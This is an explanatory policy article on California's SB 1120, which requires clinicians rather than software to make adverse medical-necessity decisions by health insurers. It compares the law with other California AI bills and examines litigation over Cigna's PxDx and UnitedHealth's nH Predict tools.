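# California's SB 1120 and the debate over human review of AI in health insurance

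## What does SB 1120 require, and how did it come to say that?

California's Senate Bill 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, bars health insurers from letting artificial intelligence, or any other algorithm or software tool, deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical question, may make those decisions. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 28, 2024, and insurers had to comply from January 1, 2025.

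Senator Josh Becker wrote the bill and Senator Rubio coauthored it, according to the enrolled text in the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024). The California Medical Association, which represents physicians, was the bill's sponsor, the outside group that backs a bill and argues for it in the legislature. Senator Melissa Hurtado, whose own bills dealt with pricing algorithms, was not an author but voted for SB 1120 when it passed the Senate floor 37–0 on May 23, 2024. CalMatters' *SB 1120* (2024), which collects the bill's texts, votes and committee analyses, records no votes against it at any stage. The final votes were 76–0 in the Assembly and 40–0 in the Senate.

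### One request, from doctor to decision

For many services, such as an MRI scan for persistent back pain, an insurer pays only if the doctor gets its approval first. This requirement, called prior authorization, is one form of utilization review, in which the insurer checks before, during or after treatment whether care is medically necessary and will be covered. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its bill analysis *SB 1120* (2024), gave the usual arguments for and against the practice. Insurers use it to avoid paying for care patients do not need, which helps hold premiums down. It also delays treatment, burdens doctors, and leads some patients to give up on care altogether.

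The doctor's office sends the request with clinical notes, and the insurer may ask only for the further information it reasonably needs. A person or a program then compares the request with the insurer's written criteria for that service. The care must be medically necessary, judged on the patient's condition and on those criteria. California already required insurers to develop the criteria with practicing clinicians, evaluate them at least once a year, and disclose them to the doctor and patient whenever they base an adverse decision on them.

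Once the insurer has the information, it has five business days to decide, or 72 hours if the patient faces a serious and imminent threat to health. If it approves the scan, it must tell the doctor within 24 hours. If it denies the scan, delays it, or modifies the request, for instance by covering a cheaper test, it must also write to the patient within two business days with the clinical reasons. Its written notice to the doctor must give the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. The patient can file a grievance with the insurer and can seek independent medical review, California's external appeal, in which outside clinicians decide whether the denied care was medically necessary.

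### What was already law

The central rule of SB 1120 predates the bill. Subdivision (e) of section 1367.01 of the Health and Safety Code already provided that no individual other than a licensed physician or competent licensed health professional "may deny or modify requests for authorization" for reasons of medical necessity. A parallel section of the Insurance Code had the same rule. The requirements for approvals were always looser, as subdivision (d) refers to "health plan personnel" approving requests and does not require them to be licensed.

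Before 2024, an insurer whose software issued denials with no clinician involved was on weak legal ground, but subdivision (e) had gaps. It addressed individuals but not software, and it covered denials and modifications but not delays. It also did not specify what the clinician had to do before deciding. This last gap gave rise to the problems described in press reports that Becker's office gave to Senate staff, one of which described physicians who "rubber stamped" computer-generated decisions.

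### What subdivision (k) added

SB 1120 fills those gaps with a new subdivision (k), and with matching text in the Insurance Code. It applies to any insurer that uses "an artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" in utilization review based in whole or in part on medical necessity, or that works through a contractor that uses one. The bill defines artificial intelligence broadly, but little turns on the definition, because an ordinary rules engine is a software tool too. The insurer must ensure that:

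- the tool bases its determination on the patient's clinical history, the individual circumstances as the requesting doctor presents them, and other relevant information in the record;
- the tool does not rely solely on a group dataset;
- its use does not discriminate, directly or indirectly, in violation of state or federal law;
- regulators can inspect the tool for audits and compliance reviews;
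- someone periodically reviews the tool's performance, use and outcomes, and revises it "to maximize accuracy and reliability."

The remaining duties are looser. The tool must be "fairly and equitably applied," must not "supplant health care provider decisionmaking," and must not directly or indirectly harm the patient. The insurer must describe how it uses and oversees the tool in written policies, which the public can request, and must use patient data only for its stated purpose.

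The word "solely" permits the use of a model trained on thousands of other patients, as long as the patient's own record also contributes to the result. The law requires periodic review but sets no interval or minimum accuracy, and the insurer need not publish its findings.

Paragraph (2) of the subdivision forbids the tool to deny, delay or modify care when medical necessity is any part of the reason. A competent licensed clinician must determine medical necessity by "reviewing and considering" the requesting doctor's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the individual circumstances. The statute sets no minimum time for this review, and it does not prevent the clinician from seeing the software's recommendation first. The prohibition does not cover refusals unrelated to medical necessity, such as the denial of a claim for a service that the contract excludes.

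Whether software may still approve care depends on how one reads the second sentence of that paragraph, which lets only a clinician make a "determination of medical necessity." Approving an MRI scan because the patient needs it looks like such a determination. The law firm DLA Piper read the sentence literally in *California implements new AI and software regulations for insurers* (2024), writing that only a licensed professional may make one. The Department of Managed Health Care, the state agency that regulates most health plans in California, read it more narrowly. Its letter to plans, *Newly Enacted Statutes Impacting Health Plans (2024 Legislative Session)* (2024), applied the clinician requirement to "denials, delays and/or modifications," which leaves software free to approve care.

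The DMHC's reading is more persuasive. The sentence refers back to subdivision (e), which restricts only denials and modifications, and subdivision (d) still lets unlicensed staff approve requests. The duties on the tool also make sense only if it makes a "determination" of some kind. The point is less settled for the smaller group of insurers regulated by the California Department of Insurance, whose *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) repeated the statutory sentence without narrowing it.

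### How the text changed in 2024

The bill Becker introduced on February 13, 2024 was much shorter. It required insurers to ensure that a licensed physician "supervises" AI tools when those tools inform decisions to approve, modify or deny care. It did not expressly require the physician to decide individual cases.

In a joint response, three trade groups (America's Health Insurance Plans, the Association of California Life and Health Insurance Companies, and the California Association of Health Plans) told the Senate Health Committee that the bill left "supervise" undefined and could confuse regulators. They suggested "monitor" instead. Monitoring is a weaker duty, since a person can monitor a system without being responsible for what it does. But Becker had already meant to remove the supervision clause in the April 1 amendments. Committee staff explained that the clause had stayed in by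 mistake, and the April 15 amendments removed it.

The April 1 amendments replaced it with most of the duties on the tool and a rule that a competent clinician make every adverse decision. The duties had federal models. In February 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs Medicare, had published answers to frequently asked questions about its rules for Medicare Advantage, the private plans that deliver Medicare benefits. The agency allowed plans to use an algorithm to assist in coverage decisions but held them responsible for the result. Each decision had to be based on the individual patient's circumstances, so an algorithm that relied on a larger dataset instead of the patient's history, the physician's recommendation or the clinical notes would break the rule. The agency also said that AI could not change coverage criteria over time or apply criteria that the plan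 had not made public, and it told plans to check a tool for bias before using it.

SB 1120 adopted the emphasis on the individual patient and the warning about group data. It has no equally direct ban on criteria that drift, although it subjects a tool's criteria to existing state law on how insurers develop and disclose them. Other phrases resemble the federal health department's principles for trustworthy AI, which Senate staff summarized alongside the bill. One of these is that nobody should use data beyond its "intended and stated use."

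The April 1 text also contained the provision that insurers fought, which required the clinician who made an adverse decision to share "the same or similar specialty" as the requesting doctor. A rheumatologist's request, for example, would go to a rheumatologist. By May 1 the three trade groups had shifted to opposing the bill unless the legislature amended it. On June 18 the Assembly Health Committee recommended deleting the specialty rule because it would have made reviews that involve AI stricter than reviews that do not. In its analysis, the committee also cited Newsom's veto of a 2022 bill, AB 1880, which would have given doctors a same-specialty reviewer when they appealed certain drug denials. Newsom had said that bill duplicated independent medical review. The specialty rule was removed from SB 1120 on June 20.

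Accounts of what the insurers opposed differ, and the confusion starts with the privacy committee's analysis for its July 2 hearing. In the synopsis, committee staff wrote that the three groups opposed the bill unless it dropped the requirement that a clinician have "final approval" of decisions involving AI. But in the letter quoted in the same analysis, the insurers objected to "narrow clinical peer review language" that would limit who could conduct reviews, and they named the specialty rule. They argued that existing law already required a competent reviewer and offered independent medical review when the treating doctor disagreed. They also wrote that they had used automated tools for years, that they did not use them "in isolation" to make decisions, and that health professionals monitored them. They accepted that much of the bill mirrored federal guidelines.

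The error may have come from the letter. The insurers asked the legislature to remove paragraph (k)(3), which in that spring's drafts held both the clinician rule and the specialty rule. Taken literally, the request would have removed both. But the letter's argument concerns only the specialty rule, which suggests that the insurers objected only to that rule. Consistent with this, Senate staff found no opposition on file on August 28, even though the bill by then banned software outright from making adverse decisions. The letter is good evidence that the insurers did not campaign against clinician review as such, but much weaker evidence for their account of their own practice, which the committee had no means of testing.

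The explicit ban on software denying, delaying or modifying care was added on August 23, a week before the Assembly vote. Through July, the bill required a clinician to make adverse decisions by "considering" the doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Amendments on August 22 changed this to "reviewing and considering," required any professional who stood in for a physician to be licensed, and added the clause on group datasets. They also narrowed the discrimination clause. Earlier drafts listed protected traits, including expected length of life, degree of medical dependency and quality of life, but the final wording forbids only discrimination that other state or federal law already prohibits.

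### Penalties and costs

The DMHC's director may impose an administrative penalty for each failure to comply, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The Insurance Commissioner has the same power over insurers that the Department of Insurance regulates. The section sets no amounts. A willful violation by a health plan under the DMHC is also a crime under the Knox-Keene Act, the 1975 law that governs such plans. The law firm Reed Smith (2024) warned clients of both civil and criminal penalties. The DMHC must also check compliance during its periodic on-site surveys of each plan.

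To begin enforcement, the DMHC required plans to submit a filing by March 21, 2025. Each plan had to disclose whether it or its contractors used tools covered by SB 1120 and in what capacity, affirm that it met each of the law's requirements, and submit its updated policies. The DMHC did not ask for denial counts or error rates in the filing.

The department's estimate of its costs for the first full year fell by almost half as the bill moved from the Senate to the Assembly.

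| Fiscal year | DMHC estimate, spring text | DMHC estimate, July text |
|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| 2025–26 | $4.67 million | $2.44 million |
| 2026–27 | $4.19 million | $2.46 million |
| 2027–28 | $3.78 million | $2.51 million |
| 2028–29 and each later year | about $4.78 million | $3.51 million |

The specialty rule was dropped between the two estimates, which probably explains some of the difference, though the legislative analyses don't explain it. The later figures cover new survey methods, reviews of plan filings, and about twenty extra enforcement referrals a year from 2026–27. Health plans fund the department through assessments, and by the department's rule of thumb, $2.44 million is roughly five cents per enrollee in a full-service plan. The state Department of Finance nevertheless opposed the bill because of costs outside the state's budget plan and possible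 effects on premiums. Legislative staff repeated the July figures after the August amendments, so the ban on software denials never had a separate published estimate.

### Which insurers the law reaches

SB 1120 applies to the plans that the DMHC regulates and to the health insurers ("disability insurers" in the statute) that the Department of Insurance regulates. The DMHC says on its letterhead that it protects the health care rights of more than 29.8 million Californians. The law also applies when an insurer delegates utilization review to a medical group. Molina Healthcare, in *Immediate Compliance Required Artificial Intelligence Use Restrictions* (2026), told its contracted providers that they may not use AI in a way that results in a denial, delay or modification "without review by a qualified clinician." The statute is a little stricter, because it requires the clinician to make the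 decision.

The new subdivision applies to Medi-Cal, the state's Medicaid program for people with low incomes, only if the state obtains any federal approvals it needs and federal funding is not put at risk. In December 2024 the DMHC wrote that the state had not yet received the approvals and that Medi-Cal plans "will be required" to demonstrate compliance until it did. The statute implies the opposite, and the DMHC may have accidentally left out a "not".

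SB 1120 does not cover Medicare Advantage plans. Federal law governs those plans and displaces most state regulation, and the DMHC exempted them from its filing. Their members rely on the federal rules that the bill borrowed from.

The other large exception is for self-insured employer plans. Many employers pay their workers' medical claims from their own funds and hire an insurer only to administer the plan. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) usually exempts such private plans from state insurance law, as the trade publication Becker's noted in *Federal vs. state AI rules*. ERISA does require a "full and fair" review of claims, but SB 1120's specific duties do not apply. Two Californians with cards from the same insurer can therefore have different protections, depending on whether the insurer or the employer pays their claims.

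The law professor Jennifer Oliva proposes a way around this in *Regulating Healthcare Coverage Algorithms in the Shadow of ERISA*, a 2026 article that Monahan (2026) reviewed in *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials*. ERISA preempts state laws that "relate to" an employee benefit plan, but courts have generally let laws of general application stand, including product safety rules. Oliva therefore proposes that states regulate the software as a product and place the duties on its vendor. A vendor would have to validate a coverage algorithm before selling it and submit to surveillance afterward, much as makers of high-risk medical devices do, and patients could sue. An algorithm would then have to meet the same standard in every kind of plan.

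Oliva concedes that courts might still find such a law preempted for self-insured employer plans, which SB 1120 doesn't cover either. Monahan calls the current situation a "regime of nothing." That is a fair description of state law for those plans, but it overlooks what California already requires of the insurers it regulates. The main difference between the proposal and SB 1120 is that the proposal would require testing the tool before use, while SB 1120 relies on a clinician to catch the tool's mistakes case by case.

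Congress could also limit SB 1120. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (KFF, 2026) describes a Trump administration framework that recommends federal legislation to preempt many state AI laws. Such legislation might preempt SB 1120 but not subdivision (e), which never mentions software.

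## How does SB 1120 compare with California's other AI bills of 2024?

Newsom signed SB 1120 on the same day as AB 3030, which deals with AI-written messages from health care providers to patients. The next day he vetoed SB 1047, which would have regulated developers of the largest AI models. Two other bills, AB 2930 on automated decisions and SB 1154 on pricing algorithms, failed in the legislature. Of the four bills in the table, only SB 1120 requires a human to decide individual cases.

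| Bill | What it regulates | Whom it binds | What it asks of a human | Enforcer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1120 (Becker) | Software in utilization review | Health insurers | A clinician makes every adverse decision on medical necessity | DMHC, Department of Insurance | Signed September 28, 2024 |
| AB 3030 (Calderon) | AI-generated messages about a patient's health | Hospitals, clinics, doctors' offices | Review is optional, but it removes the duty to warn the patient | Health facility regulators, medical boards | Signed September 28, 2024 |
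| SB 1047 (Wiener) | Training and release of the largest AI models | Developers, operators of large computing clusters | Senior staff ensure that the developer follows its safety protocol | Attorney General | Vetoed September 29, 2024 |
| SB 1154 (Hurtado) | Pricing algorithms that use competitors' private data | Businesses that use or distribute them | An executive certifies reports to the state | Attorney General | Failed in the Senate |

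### AB 3030 and the reviewed message

AB 3030, by Assemblymember Lisa Calderon, applies when a hospital, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to communicate with patients about their health. It covers answers to questions about test results, for example, but not appointment reminders or bills. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024) requires each communication to carry a disclaimer that AI generated it and to explain how to reach a human, who can be a health care provider or another appropriate person. The disclaimer must appear at the beginning of a letter or email, stay on display throughout an online chat or video, and be spoken at the start and end of an audio message.

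The disclaimer and contact instructions are not required if a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" the communication.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's April 2024 analysis, *AB 3030 (Calderon)*, describes an earlier draft that required a disclaimer on written messages even after human review. The disclaimer would have said that AI had generated the message and a human had reviewed it. Committee staff wanted patients to be able to treat such messages with suitable skepticism. Amendments on June 27 added the exemption for reviewed messages, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2024).

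In August, Farouk and Soares (2024) told a Senate committee in *AB 3030 (Calderon)* that the California Hospital Association and the California Medical Association were neutral on the amended bill. They welcomed the latest amendment but acknowledged that patients want to know whether a message really came from their doctor. Patients often won't find out because of the bill's exemption.

AB 3030 does not define "reviewed." It sets no minimum time and requires neither a record of the review nor a check of the message against the patient's chart. A provider who glances at a draft before sending it gets the same exemption as one who spends ten minutes on it. SB 1120 is more demanding, since it lists what the clinician must consider and existing law requires a clinician's name on the denial.

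An experiment shows why the difference matters. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes how researchers from MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory asked 20 primary care physicians to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four drafts contained significant errors. At least 65% of the physicians missed each error, 35% to 45% sent each faulty draft unedited, and only one physician corrected all four. Five physicians noticed that one draft attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. If a California practice had sent these replies to real patients, none would have needed a disclaimer, provided the physician's reading counted as review.

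The experiment was small and used invented patients, and clinicians appear more selective in practice. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 health professionals at a New York health system and found that they used only 19.4% of the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* likewise found that clinicians in real-world pilots used few drafts, and that nearly all drafts needed editing before being sent. But a clinician can reject most drafts and still overlook a mistake in one that reads well. Better drafts could make this more likely, because people pay less attention as a tool becomes more reliable. The MedStar team raised this concern about its own participants.

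The exemption encourages a practice to have someone read the message, which is better than sending it unread, but it doesn't reward careful reading. The incentive to read carefully has to come from the provider's professional duties and fear of liability, which existed before AB 3030. The April wording would have left patients better informed, but a practice might have seen less reason to pay for review, since the message would carry an AI label whether or not anyone reviewed it.

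### SB 1047 and the veto

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 targeted a different kind of harm. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. It also covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model, if that further training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds, but the dollar minimums would have changed only with inflation.

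The bill's duties concerned "critical harm," which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The term also covered damage on that scale from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, and other harms of comparable severity. Wrongly denying one patient an MRI scan would have been far outside the definition.

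Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol that included tests for critical harm. The developer would have had to publish the protocol with limited redactions. It could not have released the model, or used it for much beyond testing, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours, according to Inside Global Tech, and the Attorney General could have sued.

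The bill passed the legislature at the end of August. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that cost and computing power were poor measures of danger. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security." He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a system was deployed in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. He contrasted SB 1047 with more than a dozen bills he had signed in the previous 30 days, which he described as regulating specific,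 known risks.

The objection that SB 1047 ignored how a model is deployed is strong for harms that depend on the setting. Screening requests for chemotherapy is more dangerous than suggesting recipes, but a computing threshold cannot separate the two when the same model does both. The objection is much weaker for the harms that SB 1047 listed. A person who wants help with a biological weapon needs access to a capable model, and it makes little difference whether the company sells that model for medicine or for recipes. Newsom's point about small models is an argument for a broader law.

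### Regulating the use or the model

Supporters of sector laws can point to SB 1120 as a model. Press reports and lawsuits over denied care had already made the harm familiar. The DMHC already surveyed health plans, and insurers were already answerable for the denials they issued, so nobody had to work out who should bear the new duties. In its April analysis of AB 3030, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection similarly called that bill "an efficient approach" because it picked out a high-risk use and changed how people could use the technology there. Rules this specific are also easier to pass, and no legislator voted against SB 1120.

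The main weakness of sector laws is their limited coverage. Laws on utilization review or patient messages do nothing about a model that helps someone attack a hospital's computer network. Sector laws also tend to arrive after a harm has become familiar, so they are poorly suited to a harm that could kill large numbers of people the first time it occurs. And they usually bind the organization that uses a tool, such as an insurer or a hospital, which may know little about how the developer trained or tested the model it bought.

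Defenders of the sector approach reply that a general law burdens companies whose products pose no such danger, because of risks that nobody has measured. Newsom wanted any framework to follow the evidence on what AI systems could do. SB 1047's supporters answered the objection about burden in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, arguing that the bill covered only a very small set of developers and required little or nothing new of companies that build applications. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed in its analysis of the bill, saying that the required risk assessments largely matched what the covered developers already claimed to do.

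On the question of evidence, Newsom conceded that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting and that a California-only approach might be justified. His objection to SB 1047's scope was stronger, because the bill's fixed $100 million minimum would have excluded a model that cost less to train, however dangerous it was.

The two approaches compete for political attention more than they conflict in law. The same Assembly committee supported the reasoning behind both AB 3030 and SB 1047. SB 1047 would not have helped a patient whose insurer wrongly refused an MRI scan, and SB 1120 was no reason to veto SB 1047.

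AB 2930, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have required users of AI-powered decision tools to disclose them when making a "consequential decision." Its requirements depended on the kind of decision rather than the size of the model.

Hurtado's SB 1154 was narrower in subject than SB 1120 but stricter about software. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1154 (Hurtado)* (2024), it would have banned pricing algorithms that used or were trained on competitors' nonpublic data, with penalties of at least $10,000 a day. The ban would have covered algorithms that only recommended a price, so a landlord could not have avoided it by having a manager approve every rent. SB 1120, by contrast, allows software to recommend a denial as long as a clinician makes the decision. The difference makes sense because the harm in price-fixing comes from competitors pooling their data, which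 human approval does not undo.

Twelve business and technology groups opposed SB 1154, and only Oakland Privacy supported it. CalMatters' *SB 1154* (2024) lists the bill as failed, with no action after a committee hearing was scheduled for April 23.

### What California did next

Hurtado tried again with SB 295, which covered algorithms that process confidential information from two or more competitors. The bill proposed civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation and counted each month of use as a separate violation. Hurtado has since decided not to move the bill this year, according to the California Apartment Association, which opposed it.

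Wiener had more success with SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025. While the bill was still in committee, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that, unlike SB 1047, it would require developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model in a critical incident but not to maintain that ability. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers, and gives developers 15 days to report incidents instead of SB 1047's 72 hours. Like SB 1047, it regulates developers of powerful models regardless of where those models are deployed. Newsom's signature therefore suggests that he could accept this approach if the requirements were lighter.

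In autumn 2026 California extended the sector approach from insurers to the AI that doctors use. Two laws, AB 1979 and SB 503, take effect on January 1, 2027. Both concern clinical decision support systems, which help clinicians decide on diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. An example would be software that reads a patient's electronic record and warns a nurse of a possible infection.

AB 1979 more closely resembles SB 1120. Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care* explains that hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices must take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed providers keep their independent professional judgment when AI informs care. "Reasonable steps" is a looser standard than SB 1120's flat ban on adverse decisions by software, and it doesn't specify how a hospital would show that a doctor exercised judgment rather than simply following an AI system's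 alert.

SB 503 addresses bias and applies to both developers and users of AI systems. Both must make reasonable efforts to identify systems with a known or foreseeable risk of biased effects on patients, and take reasonable steps to reduce those effects. Developers must also give their customers documents that summarize the training data, explain how they evaluated the system, and describe its known risks. Reed Smith expects customers to welcome this, because developers have generally been unwilling to share such information. SB 1120 places no comparable duty on developers.

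### Could Washington override these laws?

In 2025, congressional Republicans tried and failed to add a ten-year ban on state AI regulation to the federal budget law. That December, President Trump issued an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, according to KFF.

The order alone does not suspend SB 1120. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* argues that executive orders cannot preempt state laws in this way, though it accepts that the threat of federal involvement puts real pressure on states. The legal point seems right, because to defeat SB 1120 the task force would have to persuade a court that the Constitution or an existing federal law already overrides it. The order names state nondiscrimination protections as one target, but SB 1120 contains little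 to challenge there, since its final text forbids only discrimination that other laws already prohibit.

Federal money is another possible source of pressure. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that agencies withhold AI-related funding from states with burdensome AI rules. The recommendation, as KFF describes it, does not threaten Medicaid funding. Such a threat would be more serious for SB 1120, because the law applies to Medi-Cal only if it does not put federal funding at risk.

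An act of Congress could do much more, but Holland & Knight (2026) noted in May that Congress had yet to pass significant legislation on AI in health care. The administration's framework for such an act targets "cumbersome" state AI laws and would let states enforce general laws that protect consumers. SB 1120 could be treated as either kind of law. It names artificial intelligence, but it applies equally to any other software tool and is part of the state's ordinary rules for insurers. SB 53 would be easier to preempt because it regulates AI developers specifically.

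A broad federal override would also affect other states' rules. Alabama requires insurers that use AI for prior authorization to base decisions on the patient's own clinical history and circumstances, and Texas lets its insurance commissioner audit automated systems used in utilization review. Members of Congress from those states would have to vote against their own states' rules to remove California's.

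## Does mandatory clinician review give real oversight?

SB 1120's main protection is clinician review before any adverse decision. A clinician who reads the record may see what written criteria and software miss, such as an earlier treatment that failed or a second illness that makes the usual treatment dangerous. The clinician has a license to protect, and the requesting doctor gets the clinician's name and phone number. A person who looks at each case may also notice if a tool underestimates what some group of patients needs.

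As part of his argument, Senator Becker said in West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance claims* (2025) that insurers nationwide denied more than 49 million claims in 2021 and that customers appealed less than 0.2% of them. That is fewer than 100,000 appeals. With so few appeals, most mistaken denials stand, so reviewing claims before insurers deny them can protect far more patients than reviewing denials on appeal.

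Critics argue that the clinician may sign whatever the software recommends. One cause is pressure from the employer, since a doctor with thousands of cases to clear has no time to read them. Another is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when the evidence contradicts it. Legislators cannot ban this tendency the way they can ban volume targets.

### Cigna's PxDx system

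Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis," uses a list of the tests and procedures that the company accepts for particular illnesses. When a bill arrives for a test that doesn't match the patient's diagnosis, the system flags it and a company doctor signs the denial. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that, according to internal records, Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 payment requests this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

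Former Cigna employees said the doctors who signed its denials never saw patient records. One former doctor there described signing 50 denials in ten seconds. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many cases they had cleared, and one director rejected 121,000 claims in two months.

Alan Muney, the former pediatrician who developed PxDx, said the motive was the cost of review. Processing a denial with a nurse and then a doctor could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims without question. PxDx made it cheap to deny them. This suggests that a real duty of review could protect patients even when no clinician reads the claim, because an insurer that must pay for a proper review may decide that a $350 blood test isn't worth disputing.

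Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete." It said that it had built PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings and that its doctors examined claims before rejecting them. It also said that nobody lost care, because the reviews took place after treatment. That is true, but a denial after treatment leaves the patient with the bill.

Cigna has given a fuller defense in a proposed class action in California. In the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the company disputed the 1.2-second figure and said its medical directors checked the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information" before approving a denial. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm." Whether it is one would matter little under SB 1120, which covers any software tool.

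Cigna's plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors operated the system. Judge Dale Drozd rejected that argument in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He found it unreasonable to read the promise as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button." He also held that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged a violation of subdivision (e), the older California rule that only a competent clinician may deny care. On a motion to dismiss, a judge must assume the allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish what Cigna's doctors did.

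The case is still some way from trial. Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). In it, the two sides proposed deadlines of October 29, 2026 for the plaintiffs to request class certification and January 11, 2027 for Cigna to respond.

SB 1120 would prohibit PxDx as ProPublica described it, because the doctors never saw the clinical history that the law requires them to review, and the new subdivision expressly covers reviews after treatment. Even Cigna's account is hard to reconcile with the law, because its list of what the medical directors checked does not mention clinical history. Cigna's best argument would be that the law requires them to review the history only "as applicable," and that a routine test may not call for it.

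But a prohibition still has to be enforced. Subdivision (e) was already in force when Cigna's doctors signed those denials, and Cigna had used the system for more than a decade before reporters obtained its records. A former executive told ProPublica that some managers had worried about a "legal gray zone" and that the legal department had approved the idea. SB 1120 removes much of that gray zone, but regulators still have to find out how doctors review the cases sent to them.

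### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The dispute over nH Predict, a tool made by UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, concerns a subtler kind of influence. The tool compares a patient with a database of about six million others and predicts how many days of care the patient will need after leaving the hospital. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), brought by or for people who had private Medicare Advantage plans, alleges that UnitedHealth used the tool "in place of real medical professionals" to cut off care. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had fractured a leg and ankle. UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and the family then paid for nearly a year of care until Lokken's death.

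The often-repeated claim that the tool has a 90% error rate also comes from the lawsuit. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) explains that 90% is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and that the plaintiffs say only about 0.2% of patients appealed. On those figures, fewer than two denials per thousand were both appealed and reversed, and the rest might have been right or wrong. The 90% figure is good evidence that appealing was worthwhile, but it doesn't measure the tool's error rate.

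UnitedHealth told the court that it began using nH Predict on July 1, 2019. According to a sworn declaration, naviHealth does not use it for inpatient rehabilitation facilities or long-term acute care hospitals, so the dispute concerns skilled nursing facilities. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the magistrate judge cited a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute claims more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The timing suggests that the software may have contributed, but UnitedHealth also changed contractors and procedures, so the increase doesn't show the software's own effect.

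Potter also writes that internal naviHealth documents, first reported by STAT, set a 2023 target for staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the days the tool predicted, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If that is accurate, employees had a strong reason to follow the prediction whatever they thought of the patient's condition.

UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* quotes a spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes naviHealth, who told Becker's that the tool is a guide to the help a patient may need in the facility and at home. The spokesperson said coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan. The magistrate judge left the question of whether the tool makes coverage decisions for later in the case.

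Federal law displaced several of the plaintiffs' state claims, but the trial judge let them pursue breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth had stated in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, so the case depends on whether those people made them. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace physicians, how the company's AI Review Board oversaw it, and how naviHealth evaluated and paid its care coordinators. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the source code.

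By August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a defense based on regulated insurance rates, according to the *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the court gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to seek class certification and said it expects the case to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027.

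SB 1120 would not have protected these patients, because it doesn't cover Medicare Advantage. If a California plan that the law covers had used the same tool, whether the insurer broke the law would depend on whose account is right. If the software in effect chose the last day of coverage, the insurer would be in violation. If the software only supplied a prediction, and a physician read the record and ended coverage on the predicted day, the insurer would probably be complying. A regulator could argue that a 1% target makes the tool "supplant" clinical decisions, which the law forbids, but no provision mentions targets. SB 1120 is therefore much better suited to stopping bulk denials like PxDx than to stopping pressure on a clinician who reads the record.

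### What experiments show about automation bias

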